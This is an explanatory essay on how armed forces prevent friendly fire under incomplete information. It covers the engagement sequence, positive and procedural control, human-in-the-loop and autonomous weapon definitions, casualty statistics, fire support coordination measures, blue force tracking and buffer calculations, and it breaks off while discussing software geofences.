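# Controlling fire and preventing friendly fire with incomplete information, from crewed forces to autonomous weapons

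## What friendly fire is and how people control an engagement

Friendly fire is an attack that hits the attacker's own or allied forces when the attacker believes the target is hostile or the area is clear. US military writing also calls it fratricide. It has occurred in every American war, according to the encyclopedia entry *Friendly Fire*. The Confederate general "Stonewall" Jackson, for example, died in 1863 after one of his own soldiers shot him by mistake. It still happens with modern equipment, as in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

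During the ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, two American A-10 pilots mistook two British armoured vehicles for Iraqi T-55 tanks and fired on them (Stars and Stripes, 2003). Nine soldiers died and twelve were wounded. The pilots aimed accurately but had misidentified their targets. An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to effect. Controlling it means giving people the chance to catch such an error before the weapon hits, or setting conditions under which the error cannot occur.

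### What counts as friendly fire

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) gives the official US definition. It covers people whom US or friendly forces "mistakenly or accidentally" kill or wound in action while fighting an enemy or firing at what they believe is one. This includes both choosing the wrong target, as the A-10 pilots did, and missing the right one, as when a mortar crew aims at an enemy trench and drops a round on its own infantry. The definition also includes incidents that damage only equipment, and it counts some people who are not soldiers as friendly, such as contractors and aid workers who accompany the force.

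Hostile intent separates friendly fire from an ordinary accident. A soldier who wounds a comrade while cleaning a rifle was not shooting at anybody, so the department calls the event a "mishap", meaning an unplanned event that causes injury or damage. Murdering a comrade is not friendly fire either, because the killer knows whom he is shooting.

Civilian harm is a separate category from friendly fire, though the boundary has changed. *Fratricide Avoidance*, an appendix to a US Army manual, counted neutral and noncombatant victims as fratricide too, so casualty figures from different manuals and periods may not measure the same thing. One reason to separate the two is that civilian harm is not always a mistake. A commander may attack a lawful target knowing that civilians nearby will probably die, and the law of war permits this unless the expected harm is excessive compared with the military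 advantage. When civilian harm is a mistake, however, it resembles friendly fire. Larry Lewis, writing in 2018 for the research organisation CNA, treats both as "inadvertent engagement". In one of his examples from Afghanistan, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, an error they could as easily have made about a friendly patrol.

"Unintended engagement" is a wider US term than friendly fire. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets US policy on autonomous weapons, uses it for any use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missile that homes in on a neutral tanker and a gun that shoots down a friendly helicopter are both examples.

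The word "intend" is ambiguous here. The A-10 pilots intended to hit those two vehicles but did not intend to hit British ones. The definition covers their case only if "intend" refers to the kind of thing they meant to attack, which is the sensible reading. The distinction matters more when software selects the target, because a weapon may strike an object that matches its target description, with every component working, and still hit a friend.

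### One engagement, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a warship's radar detects an object at night, 60 kilometres away and closing at 250 metres per second. If the object is an attacker, it will reach the ship in four minutes.

The crew first *detects* it. The U.S. Army's glossary of military terms defines detection as perceiving an object of possible military interest but not yet recognising it. The crew then *tracks* the object, joining successive radar returns into one line with a course and a speed. If two aircraft cross paths, the system may swap their labels, so an identification that was correct a minute ago is now attached to the wrong aircraft.

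Then the crew tries to *identify* the object. It may send an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, a coded radio question that a friendly transponder answers. An answer is good evidence that the object is friendly. But a friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its transponder is broken or switched off, so the crew also looks at where the object came from, how it is flying and whether any friendly aircraft should be there at that hour.

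Someone with the authority to fire must now *decide*, using the identification and the orders in force. That person may not know the latest orders, for example if headquarters sent a message five minutes ago forbidding fire and it never reached the ship. Before releasing the weapon, the crew must *clear* the shot by checking that no friendly force or protected object lies near the target or along the weapon's path. Shooting at a correctly identified enemy can still be a mistake if a friendly fighter is chasing it.

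After *release*, the crew *watches*, because it may get better information while the missile is in the air. For example, a pilot may radio that the ship is firing at him. The crew can *stop* some missiles by commanding them to break off or destroy themselves, but it can't stop a shell. If nobody stops the weapon, the crew *assesses* the result and considers firing again. Unless somebody rechecks the identification, any error in it will carry over to the second shot.

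If the missile takes 40 seconds to reach its target and the crew wants time for a second attempt, about two and a half minutes remain for everything that must happen before firing.

Military doctrine has its own names for this sequence. In *dynamic targeting*, which deals with targets that appear too late to plan for, NATO forces find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In *deliberate targeting*, they work ahead of time from lists. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes both as a series of filters. Political leaders first decide which sets of targets are eligible. Staffs then research candidates, check that each is a lawful objective, rank them and approve some for attack. The people carrying out the attack must still acquire positive identification, which means establishing by sight, electronic sensors or other means that the thing in front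 of them is the approved target.

Most human control therefore comes well before anyone fires. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws on conversations and interviews with more than fifty military practitioners, argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. It cites one estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. The final check before firing is still especially important for preventing friendly fire, because staff can establish weeks ahead that an enemy tank battalion is a lawful target, but not that the vehicles below a particular pilot belong to it.

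### The facts that go missing

The shooter may not know where friendly forces are, what the object is, whether the last report is still true, or whether an order arrived.

Knowing where friendly forces are can partly substitute for knowing what an object is, and vice versa. A tank gunner who is certain that no friendly vehicle is within five kilometres can avoid fratricide without recognising the shape in his sight, though he still needs to recognise it if civilians may be about. If he can recognise it beyond doubt, he does not need a map of friendly positions. The danger arises when he is unsure of both. *Fratricide Prevention*, an appendix to a US Army manual, reduces prevention to leaders knowing where their soldiers are and where they want them to fire. An appendix of the same name in another manual lists the conditions in which fratricide has been most likely: the early stages of combat,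 poor visibility, and boundaries between neighbouring units. Poor visibility makes objects harder to identify, and friendly soldiers across a boundary belong to another unit, so a leader is less likely to know where they are.

Position reports quickly go out of date. An object that moves at speed *v* can be anywhere within a distance *v × t* of its last known position after time *t*. A vehicle driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in ten minutes, so ten minutes after a report it can be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. After twenty minutes the circle is four times as large. The vehicle's symbol on a commander's screen looks the same in both cases unless the display shows the age of the report.

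A lost order is harder to notice than the rest because the crew hears the same radio silence as when nobody has sent anything. If no cancellation arrives, the crew cannot tell whether the attack still stands or the link has failed.

### Positive and procedural control

Armed forces have two broad ways to cope with these gaps. Under *positive control*, someone tracks the forces involved in real time and directs or approves each action. For example, an air controller watches a friendly fighter and an unknown aircraft on radar and tells the fighter pilot to fire or to hold. Under *procedural control*, the forces keep to rules, areas, routes and times they agreed beforehand, so they don't need live contact. Between 04:00 and 04:30, for example, aircraft might fly home through a corridor ten kilometres wide while the air defence crews below avoid firing into it.

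Positive control is better when it works, since the controller can respond to what is happening. But it needs sensors that cover the area, a radio link that stays up, and a controller with enough attention for the task. An enemy can jam the link, a ship may keep its transmitters off to avoid giving away its position, and one controller can talk to only so many pilots at once. Procedure avoids these problems by having people exchange information earlier, while they can still talk, so forces rely on it when information or communication is poor.

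A corridor agreed in advance depends on a forecast of where and when friendly aircraft will fly. A pilot with a damaged engine may come home outside the corridor or half an hour late, and the gunners then have good reason to treat him as an intruder. A planner may change the times but fail to notify one battery. An enemy who learns the route can fly down it, and the agreement limits the gunners' freedom to fire at any attacker inside the corridor. In practice, forces use procedures as the default and have a controller grant exceptions while the radio works.

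### Where the human decision sits

In remote operation, an operator steers a vehicle or aircraft without being aboard. The operator still picks the target and fires, but the evidence for that decision comes through a camera and a data link that can lag, narrow the view or fail.

The other arrangements change when a person controls the decision to engage. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon engages only after a person approves that target. With a *human on the loop*, it engages by itself unless a person stops it in time. In fully autonomous operation, no one intervenes after activation, so people must exercise control beforehand by choosing the kind of target, the area and the period. In the warship's sequence, a person would approve the engagement, watch and stop it if necessary, or set those limits before the first detection.

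The US Department of Defense directive classifies weapons a little differently. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So a munition that an operator sends to attack a particular column of tanks is semi-autonomous, while one that he sends to attack any T-72 in a valley is autonomous. This distinction matters in practice for friendly fire because opposing armies sometimes have the same equipment, as Russia and Ukraine do with the T-72.

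Under the policy, a "fire and forget" missile, which homes by itself after launch, can count as semi-autonomous even though nobody may be able to recall it. The policy relies on tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen target. A human in the loop may therefore be unable to stop the shot after launch. Weapons with a human on the loop count as autonomous, in a subclass that the department calls operator-supervised.

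This kind of automation is decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships, entered service in 1980. According to Sari, it searches for targets, detects, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement. He argues that people still do part of the selecting even for an autonomous weapon, because they define the target profile that it compares with its sensor data. He also distinguishes such weapons from decision-support software, which produces assessments and recommendations. With that software, a person still makes at least one decision before any force is used, though that decision can be just a click to confirm.

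The vocabulary is still unsettled. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The meaning of "in the loop" also varies. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, revised US targeting doctrine describes a human in the loop as one who *initiates* actions, and anticipates systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". By that definition, a person who approves every target a machine proposes is arguably not in the loop, though the usual definition would include them. A Spanish version of the report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, adds that a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems,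 so the 2023 definitions may change.

Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, and he uses the figure to argue that human judgment at the moment of firing will not remove the risk.

### Waiting and firing

In every arrangement so far, waiting for certainty exposes the force to attack, while firing early risks hitting friendly forces. The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off in its directive, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

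A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is hostile, *F* the loss if the crew fires and it was a friend, and *H* the expected loss if the crew holds fire and it was an enemy. Firing has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose the aircraft, if friendly, has two people aboard. If an enemy that gets through would certainly kill 300 sailors, the threshold is 2/302, or under 1 per cent, and the crew should shoot at almost anything. If the ship's other defences leave only a one in ten chance of a hit that kills 30, then *H* is 3 and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. This example uses made-up numbers and leaves out a great deal. But a frightened crew will tend to picture the first case, which is one reason commanders set rules in advance.

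Waiting changes both sides of the inequality. More evidence moves *p* towards zero or one, while *H* grows as the chances to intercept run out. Better preparation can ease this trade-off by supplying evidence sooner. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan considered risks to civilians when planning operations and studied normal civilian activity beforehand. Lewis reports fewer civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the mission. This finding concerns civilians rather than friendly forces, and often places that troops could watch for days. A ship's crew with four minutes to decide must do most of that preparation before the radar detects anything.

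## How often forces hit their own side, and what the counts can show

US military writers long put friendly fire at about 2 per cent of casualties, on very little evidence. *Amicicide* (Shrader, 1982), an early general study for the US Army, found no reliable totals and relied on partial figures. The French general Alexandre Percin had alleged that French artillery killed 75,000 of its own side in the First World War. Shrader divided this by about 4.9 million French casualties and got 1.5 per cent. (If all 75,000 died, he should have divided by the much smaller number of French dead.) A survey of the first hundred Americans wounded in Korea found two friendly-fire cases. Official statistics for Vietnam listed 1,326 of 46,397 hostile deaths, or 2.85 per cent, under "misadventure", but Shrader could not establish what the word covered.

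He warned against speculating from such "slim and slippery data", but still estimated that friendly fire caused less than 2 per cent of casualties. He calculated his figure of 15,480 American friendly-fire casualties in the Second World War by taking 2 per cent of 774,000, rather than by counting cases.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report by a research agency of the US Congress, revised the estimate upwards. It relied on a few surveys in which doctors had closely examined how each casualty happened. James Hopkins, for example, kept records for his own battalion in New Georgia and Burma, examining the wounded and interviewing men after the fighting. In Vietnam, Army surveyors recorded which weapon had caused each wound. Army colonel David Sa'adah later counted the wounds caused by four weapons that almost certainly belonged to US or allied troops: the M16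 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, the Claymore mine and artillery other than mortars.

Counting deaths only, these surveys compare with two later wars as follows. The Iraq figure comes from Lewis's paper for CNA (2018).

| Count | Friendly-fire deaths | Deaths in the count | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 16 | 102 | 16% | Office of Technology Assessment |
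| Bougainville, 1944 | 63 | 395 | 16% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 30 | 99 | 30% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Vietnam, autopsies, 1967–68 | 51 | 500 | 10% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Gulf War, US forces, 1991 | 35 | 146 | 24% | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Iraq, US forces, 2003 | 19 | 109 | 17% | CNA |

The first three rows use the surveys' own definitions, and Hopkins counted accidents with weapons. Under the Army's later, narrower definition, the shares fall to 13, 15 and 24 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the Gulf War total as 148 in its text and 146 in its table, but the share rounds to 24 per cent either way.

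The report suggests that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal. The surveys show that 2 per cent is too low for the units they covered, but they are a weak basis for a general rate. The three from the Second World War all come from jungle fighting. In the Bougainville autopsies, which covered a quarter of the dead in the wider survey, the friendly-fire share was nearly twice the survey's, so the estimate depends heavily on which bodies the doctors examined. The Vietnam method leaves out every weapon that both sides used, so it is more likely to undercount friendly fire than to overcount it, though it would wrongly include casualties from M16s the enemy had captured.

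### What the percentage measures

Friendly fire's share of a force's deaths depends partly on how many soldiers the enemy kills, so even a perfect count of deaths would not show how prone the force is to shoot its own side. Suppose that in each of two wars a force engages 10,000 targets and hits its own side 20 times, or twice per thousand engagements, killing 30 of its own soldiers. In the first war the enemy kills another 1,470, so friendly fire accounts for 2 per cent of the 1,500 deaths. In the second the enemy kills only 90, so friendly fire accounts for 25 per cent of the 120 deaths, even though the force made mistakes at the same rate.

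Friendly fire's share of deaths can even rise when deaths from both friendly and enemy fire fall. If new equipment in the second war halved friendly-fire deaths to 15, and better armour cut deaths from enemy fire to 30, friendly fire would account for a third of all deaths.

The Gulf War resembles the second case. Enemy action killed 111 of the 146 Americans who died, and friendly fire killed the other 35. For those same 35 deaths to make up only 2 per cent of the total, the Iraqis would have had to kill 1,715 Americans. The Office of Technology Assessment concludes that friendly fire in 1991 was no worse than in earlier wars by any absolute measure. It also mentions comparing friendly fire deaths with the losses a force inflicts, and 35 is well under 1 per cent of the 20,000 or more Iraqi deaths. The Office prefers the share of own casualties for wars like this one, where victory is not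 much in doubt and planners mainly want to know what is killing their soldiers. That seems right for finding where lives might be saved, but the share is a poor guide to whether troops are getting more careful.

The percentage also depends on which deaths are included. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence researchers, list the same 19 American friendly-fire deaths in Iraq but give 13.67 per cent, because their total of 139 includes 30 fatal accidents. Their British figure is 6 out of 33, or 18 per cent. Counting only deaths from enemy and friendly fire, as CNA does for the Americans, raises it to 6 out of 14, or 43 per cent.

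With numbers this small, a single incident can change the result substantially. CNA reports that American aircraft killed at least ten Marines in one incident at Nasiriyah in March 2003. If those ten are among the 19, that incident accounts for more than half the American total.

A better denominator would reflect how much opportunity a force had to make mistakes. Syms (2008), in *Friendly fire, historical analysis, and why database size counts*, uses the *unit-day*, meaning one battalion-sized unit in the field for one day. British forces had 20 known incidents in 242 unit-days in the Falklands in 1982 (0.08 per unit-day), 20 in 87 in Kuwait in 1991 (0.23) and 46 in 637 in Iraq in 2003 (0.07). A sample from Normandy in 1944 gave about 0.1. Syms calls the rates broadly similar and infers that human error under stress matters more than technology. But the Kuwait rate is about three times the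 Falklands and Iraq rates, too large a gap to put down to chance. Syms attributes it to the short, intense campaign. Unit-days don't account for intensity, because they count a day spent waiting the same as a day spent shooting.

Counting mistakes per engagement would deal with this, but armies in combat seldom know how many times they fired and at what. A weapon that fires rarely, such as the Patriot air defence missile, which killed three allied airmen in Iraq in 2003, can have a low total of mistakes but a high rate per engagement. Exercises do provide such counts. According to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence* (2002), a report on how British forces tell friend from foe, 12 per cent of engagements in army exercises in 1995 would have involved friendly fire. At the US Army's National Training Center, 3.6 per cent of simulated artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only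 about a third of the missions hit anything, so roughly one in ten of those hit friendly forces.

These rates can't be applied directly to war. The British exercises involved only the army, fighting an opponent of equal capability. Soldiers may also shoot more freely when nobody can die, and the Ministry of Defence keeps its exercise data separate for reasons like this.

### Incidents that nobody records

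Shrader lists several reasons why units fail to report friendly fire. Commanders may fear for their reputations, want to protect the honours and benefits due to the dead, or want to avoid a quarrel with artillery they will need again. Often they don't know the fire was friendly. An infantry officer under bombardment can't easily tell whose shells are landing on him, and the gunners are several kilometres away.

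Later checks can change a count drastically. StrategyPage's *Frightening Friendly Fire Facts* (2007), a secondary source, reports that within two months the US Marine Corps revised its total since 2001 from two incidents with 19 casualties to 23 incidents with 82. StrategyPage (2010) put US Army losses since September 2001 at 30 deaths in 55 incidents, about 1 per cent of combat deaths, and called this a historic low. The low percentage may reflect real improvement, but it also reflects a larger denominator, around 3,000 deaths after years of insurgency, compared with 109 in the 2003 invasion.

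Physical evidence can reveal friendly fire that nobody suspected. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the cruiser USS *Atlanta* found 19 hits from shells carrying the green dye that another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*, used to mark its splashes. In 1991 American tanks fired depleted uranium rounds, which the Iraqis did not have. The rounds left traces on what they hit, so investigators could identify friendly hits with a quick test. Part of the apparent jump from 2 to 24 per cent therefore comes from better detection. The catalogue of historical incidents that Syms describes has a similar bias. It contains more incidents from the 2000s than from any decade since the 1940s, despite the much heavier fighting in Vietnam, and Syms attributes this to better reporting.

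Friendly-fire counts leave out most near misses. In one Gulf War case described by the Office of Technology Assessment, an American tank unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when two more vehicles appeared, heading the same way. Radio reports placed all friendly forces behind the unit. Through a thermal sight, a gunner saw that the vehicles had hot wheels, which are typical of American infantry carriers, and called out to hold fire. The vehicles were American scouts. Every earlier safeguard had failed, but the episode adds nothing to casualty totals. Those totals also exclude uncrewed aircraft, such as the drones that Ukrainian forces have lost to their own side.

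### Type of fire and cause

Shrader examined 269 incidents, mostly involving the US Army in the Second World War. Aircraft attacked friendly ground forces in 99 of them and artillery did so in 98. Ground troops fired directly on one another in 58, and ground or naval gunners fired on friendly aircraft in 15. These categories add up to 270, one more than the stated total. He left out incidents between aircraft and between ships.

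British figures cover more wars. The National Audit Office, using a Ministry of Defence database of twentieth-century incidents, found that 46 per cent involved only ground units. Syms, drawing on a catalogue of some 2,600 incidents, puts land-to-land fire at half the twentieth-century total and air-to-land fire at 19 per cent. Syms counts artillery as land-to-land fire, so the comparable figure from Shrader is 58 per cent, which combines his artillery and ground incidents. The gap is wider for air attack, which Shrader puts at 37 per cent. Shrader calls his proportions a rough approximation, and neither collection is a random sample.

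The Pentagon's list for the 1991 war, which the Office of Technology Assessment reprints, is short enough to count by hand:

| Type of fire | Incidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ground to ground | 16 | 24 |
| Air to ground | 9 | 11 |
| Ship to ship | 2 | 0 |
| Ground to air | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the eleven air-to-ground deaths came from one Maverick missile that malfunctioned in flight. An artillery round that burst too early killed another soldier. Under the Army's narrow definition, both incidents were accidents, because the crews were not deliberately firing at someone they mistook for an enemy. Without these eight deaths, friendly fire accounts for 27 of 138 deaths, or 20 per cent. There were no ground-to-air losses, in large part because the coalition won control of the air so quickly that commanders could impose very restrictive rules on firing at aircraft.

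Causes are harder to count than types of fire because an incident usually has several causes. Shrader assigned one main cause to each of his 58 ground incidents. He attributed 26 to poor coordination between units, 15 to misidentification, and 11 to inexperience or poor fire discipline, while the cause of the other six was unknown. The mix varied by theatre. Misidentification was the main cause of 12 of 18 incidents in Europe but none of 16 in the Pacific, where difficult terrain made it hard for units to keep track of each other.

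Syms's catalogue allows more than one cause per incident. It gives identification failures a larger role, at 40 per cent, with command and control errors at 37 per cent. The two often occur together. The catalogue records an average of about 1.5 causes per incident, which Syms considers a serious underestimate because closer investigation tends to reveal more.

A British case from March 2003 shows how arbitrary it can be to label an incident with a single cause. Near Basra, a Challenger 2 tank fired on hot spots that its commander took for enemy soldiers, then hit another Challenger and killed two of its crew. According to Gadsden and Outteridge's summary of the official inquiry, officers had not properly briefed changes to unit boundaries, the planners did not know about a dam that was missing from one of their maps, and the firing tank's position and range instruments were inaccurate. The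 crew also failed to complete the identification procedure. An analyst could fairly classify the incident as a failure of identification, coordination, planning or equipment, and the remedy would differ with the label.

### Measuring the effect of one precaution

None of these datasets isolates the effect of a single control measure. CNA reports that American forces introduced better identification technology, training and procedures after 2003, and that friendly fire became less of a concern. But the war also shifted from a fight between armies to a counterinsurgency during the same period, so the decline can't be credited to any one of these changes.

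Gadsden and Outteridge point out that each British board of inquiry chooses its own method and that Britain has no agreed scheme for classifying causes, which makes it hard to tell whether new equipment, procedures or training are helping. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence progress in combat identification* credited the ministry with collecting better data after the Iraq invasion, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* (2007) still found only limited analysis of the database and very little comparison with other countries.

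Incidents are so rare that a proper test would be difficult even with good records. Suppose a force suffers 0.1 incidents per unit-day, and a new device halves that rate. If incidents occur independently, an analyst would need about 470 unit-days with the device and 470 without it, in otherwise similar fighting, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The three British campaigns in Syms's comparison total 966 unit-days. Detecting a smaller improvement, or counting only fatal incidents, would take far more.

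In The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* (2025), the military analyst Christopher Lawrence writes that he knows of no definitive study since the Second World War. The historian Dermot Rooney cites in reply a Canadian study of fragments that surgeons removed from casualties in early 1945. The study attributed between 7 and 21 per cent of Allied casualties in one operation to their own artillery.

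The closest evidence to a test of individual measures comes from the National Training Center in the California desert, where instruments recorded vehicles' positions and shots. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a RAND study of 83 mock battles there, which examined what information would have prevented each of 18 friendly-fire cases. In half of them, the shooter needed only to know where a neighbouring unit was. In another third, the shooter needed the location of an isolated friendly vehicle. In the remaining sixth, friendly and opposing vehicles were so close together that only an identification device would have told them apart. The study can't show whether crews under fire would have received this information in time or acted on it. Most of the mistakes on this open ground were about where friendly forces were, but preliminary data from a smaller range in Germany, where hills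 made it easier to stay oriented, pointed more towards misidentification.

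## Separating fires and friendly forces in space and time

To keep track of neighbouring units, forces agree before the fighting who will be where and draw lines and areas on a shared map. During the fighting, vehicles and patrols also report their positions.

A *fire support coordination measure* is a line or area that permits or restricts fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), which sets out doctrine for all the US services, divides these measures into two groups. Permissive measures speed up attacks by removing the need to consult another commander first, though the crew must still identify the target and follow the rules of engagement and the law of war. Restrictive measures protect friendly forces by requiring consultation before firing or by forbidding fire altogether.

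### Lines across the battlefield

Suppose a division is attacking north with two brigades side by side, separated by a *boundary*. Each brigade may fire and move inside its own boundaries without close coordination with the other, but it normally has to coordinate with its neighbour before firing across the boundary between them. This requirement also covers smoke and illumination rounds if they would affect the neighbour's troops.

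A commander who has positively identified an enemy across a unit boundary may fire without coordinating if there is no time to do so, but should use direct fire or have someone observe where the rounds land. The exception makes sense, but it relies on correct identification near a boundary, one of the places where fratricide has been most likely.

Two more lines run across the front. In this example the *coordinated fire line* is 4 kilometres ahead of the leading troops and the *fire support coordination line* is 30 kilometres ahead. The rules for a target depend on its distance and on the weapon:

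- **At 2 kilometres**, the division's artillery must coordinate with the commander whose area contains the target, who should know whether he has a patrol nearby.
- **At 10 kilometres**, the artillery may fire without asking him, though it still has to coordinate the airspace that its shells will cross. A pilot attacking the same target needs the land commander's approval.
- **At 40 kilometres**, pilots no longer need his approval for each strike, but they must inform all affected commanders. The army must now coordinate with those commanders before firing its own long-range rockets.

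Friendly forces, such as special operations teams, may be working past the fire support coordination line, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the line does not make the ground beyond it a free-fire area. Weapons aimed beyond the line should also have no harmful effects on it or behind it.

The land commander decides where to draw this line in consultation with the other commanders concerned. Placing it close to the troops lets pilots attack more targets freely, but a fast advance may soon cross it. Placing it far ahead may leave a strip where the enemy can shelter, because the commander's artillery can't reach it and pilots can't attack there without coordination. The US Marine Corps sometimes adds a *battlefield coordination line* closer in, beyond which Marine aircraft may attack without the ground commander's approval.

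The line also has to move with the troops, and everyone affected needs to hear of the change in time. Staffs can send out a series of lines in advance, then activate each one with a short message. If a squadron misses that message, its pilots may think they are free to attack ground that friendly tanks have just entered. A poorly communicated boundary change contributed to the Challenger incident near Basra.

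When two friendly forces are converging, their common commander can draw a *restrictive fire line* between them. Neither force may let its fire or the effects of its weapons cross the line without coordinating with the other. If one force is stationary, the line usually runs closer to that force, which gives the moving one more room to manoeuvre and fire.

### Areas and airspace

Other measures enclose a piece of ground or a block of air. The rules below come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

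| Measure | Who may fire or fly | Coordination needed |
|---|---|---|
| Free-fire area | Any weapon may fire into it | None with the headquarters that set it up |
| Restrictive fire area | Any weapon that keeps to the stated restrictions | That headquarters must be consulted before anyone exceeds them |
| No-fire area | Nobody may fire into it, with two exceptions | The headquarters may approve individual missions, and a force under attack from inside may defend itself |
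| Kill box | Participating aircraft, sometimes with artillery, may attack ground targets | None with the commander who set it up |
| Airspace coordination area | Friendly aircraft fly in it, reasonably safe from friendly ground fire | Ground forces keep their fire out by distance, altitude or time |
| Air corridor | Friendly aircraft fly along it and friendly forces hold fire at them | Planners publish the route beforehand |
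| Restricted operations zone | Aircraft with permission may enter, crewed or not | The organisation that owns the zone must authorise entry |
| Coordinating altitude | Aircraft and shells may pass through this height | Users coordinate with the airspace controllers affected |

A *kill box* combines a permissive measure on the ground with a restrictive one in the air. Pilots inside it can attack without a controller directing each strike, while friendly ground forces and other aircraft stay out. If artillery also fires into the box, planners add restrictions to keep shells and aircraft apart. The arrangement depends on friendly forces outside knowing that the box exists and when it is open.

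Altitude separates aircraft from shells best in the middle of a shell's flight. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees to a range of 20 kilometres climbs to 5 kilometres. An aircraft in a block between 300 and 4,000 feet can pass safely underneath for most of that distance, but the shell is below 4,000 feet for roughly the first and last 1.3 kilometres. The last stretch is a problem for a pilot supporting troops, because the aircraft also needs to be near the target. Planners can then separate the aircraft and shells sideways or by time.

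Separation by time can keep guns silent for much longer than an aircraft takes to pass. Suppose an aircraft needs 30 seconds to cross the shells' path but may arrive up to a minute early or late. The airspace must be clear for two and a half minutes. If shells take a minute to land, the gunners must stop firing a minute before that period begins, so the guns are silent for three and a half minutes. A tighter schedule would give the guns more time to fire but leave less margin for a late aircraft.

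### Position reports and how they go stale

Lines and areas describe a plan, and troops often depart from it. *Blue force tracking* gives commanders more recent information by reporting friendly positions automatically. A vehicle finds its position by satellite navigation and transmits it to other vehicles, which show it as a blue icon on a digital map. Ukraine's Delta system also puts friendly positions on a shared map.

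The early American system was slow because reports travelled up and down through satellites several times, passing through a network operations centre that sorted and rebroadcast them. The U.S. Army's *Army to upgrade force-tracking system* describes how the system's successor, BFT 2, sends reports through a ground station instead and cuts the refresh time from minutes to seconds. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017), a weaker source, gives the old delay as up to five minutes and the new one as ten seconds or less.

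Old reports are a bigger problem for aircraft, which move faster. A helicopter flying at 70 metres a second covers 21 kilometres in five minutes. In Defense One's *Blue Force Tracking system's next gen comes closer to real time* (2008), the manager of the system's aviation version called its output a "snapshot" and said it had been good enough for five years but did not meet the stated requirement.

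A faster network removes only part of the delay. If a vehicle loses its signal, its icon may stay at its last reported position on other screens while the vehicle drives on. A force without a tracker doesn't appear at all, so an empty patch on the map may still contain friendly troops. Out-of-date icons can also make people distrust the whole display. StrategyPage reports that troops began to lose faith in the system when it kept showing roadside bombs that were no longer there.

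### How far to keep fire from a patrol

A crew that knows a patrol's last reported position can work out how far away to aim. Take a patrol on foot that last reported 120 seconds ago and walks at up to 1.5 metres a second. It may have moved 180 metres in any direction. Its reported position may be wrong by 20 metres, the weapon may land 50 metres from its aim point, and it may injure people 50 metres from where it lands. These are illustrative figures, not safety distances for a real weapon. Adding them gives

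180 + 20 + 50 + 50 = 300 metres.

The crew should therefore aim at least 300 metres from the icon. The 120 seconds must cover the whole time from the position report to impact, because the patrol keeps walking while the crew decides and the weapon flies. If the report is already 120 seconds old when the crew looks at the screen, and the weapon lands 60 seconds later, the minimum distance rises to 390 metres.

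The buffer grows with the age of the report at impact:

| Age of report | Possible movement | Buffer | Area closed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15 m | 135 m | 0.06 km² |
| 2 minutes | 180 m | 300 m | 0.28 km² |
| 5 minutes | 450 m | 570 m | 1.0 km² |
| 10 minutes | 900 m | 1,020 m | 3.3 km² |

The buffer around a ten-minute-old position report closes more than eleven times as much ground to fire as the buffer around a two-minute-old one. If the crew still uses the 300-metre circle when the report is ten minutes old, the patrol may be outside it, and the crew could aim directly at the patrol while believing that they had respected the buffer.

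Faster reporting eventually stops helping much. Once reports are less than 80 seconds old, movement adds less to the buffer than the other factors, which total 120 metres. Cutting the delay from ten seconds to one would shrink the buffer by only 13.5 metres, so by then a more accurate weapon would help more.

The sum is cautious if each figure is a maximum, since the largest errors will seldom all be in the same direction. But it is not a guarantee if the figures are averages, because a weapon with a typical error of 50 metres will sometimes miss by 100. The patrol may also run or get into a vehicle. In a vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour, it could cover a kilometre in those two minutes, more than five times the distance the crew allowed for.

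An agreed area can limit this uncertainty when reports stop. Suppose the patrol has orders to stay within 400 metres of a crossroads until it gets permission to leave. The crew can then aim anywhere at least 520 metres from the crossroads, which allows the same 120 metres for the other errors, however old the patrol's last report is. This buffer is smaller than the one for a ten-minute-old report, but it protects the patrol only if the patrol stays inside the area.

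### Turning a no-fire area into software

Unmanned platforms can use the same boundaries and buffers. A *geofence* is a no-fire area in software. The platform checks a location against stored boundaries and blocks the action if it is inside them. Working software applies this rule consistently, whereas a tired gunner may forget a boundary from the previous night's briefing.

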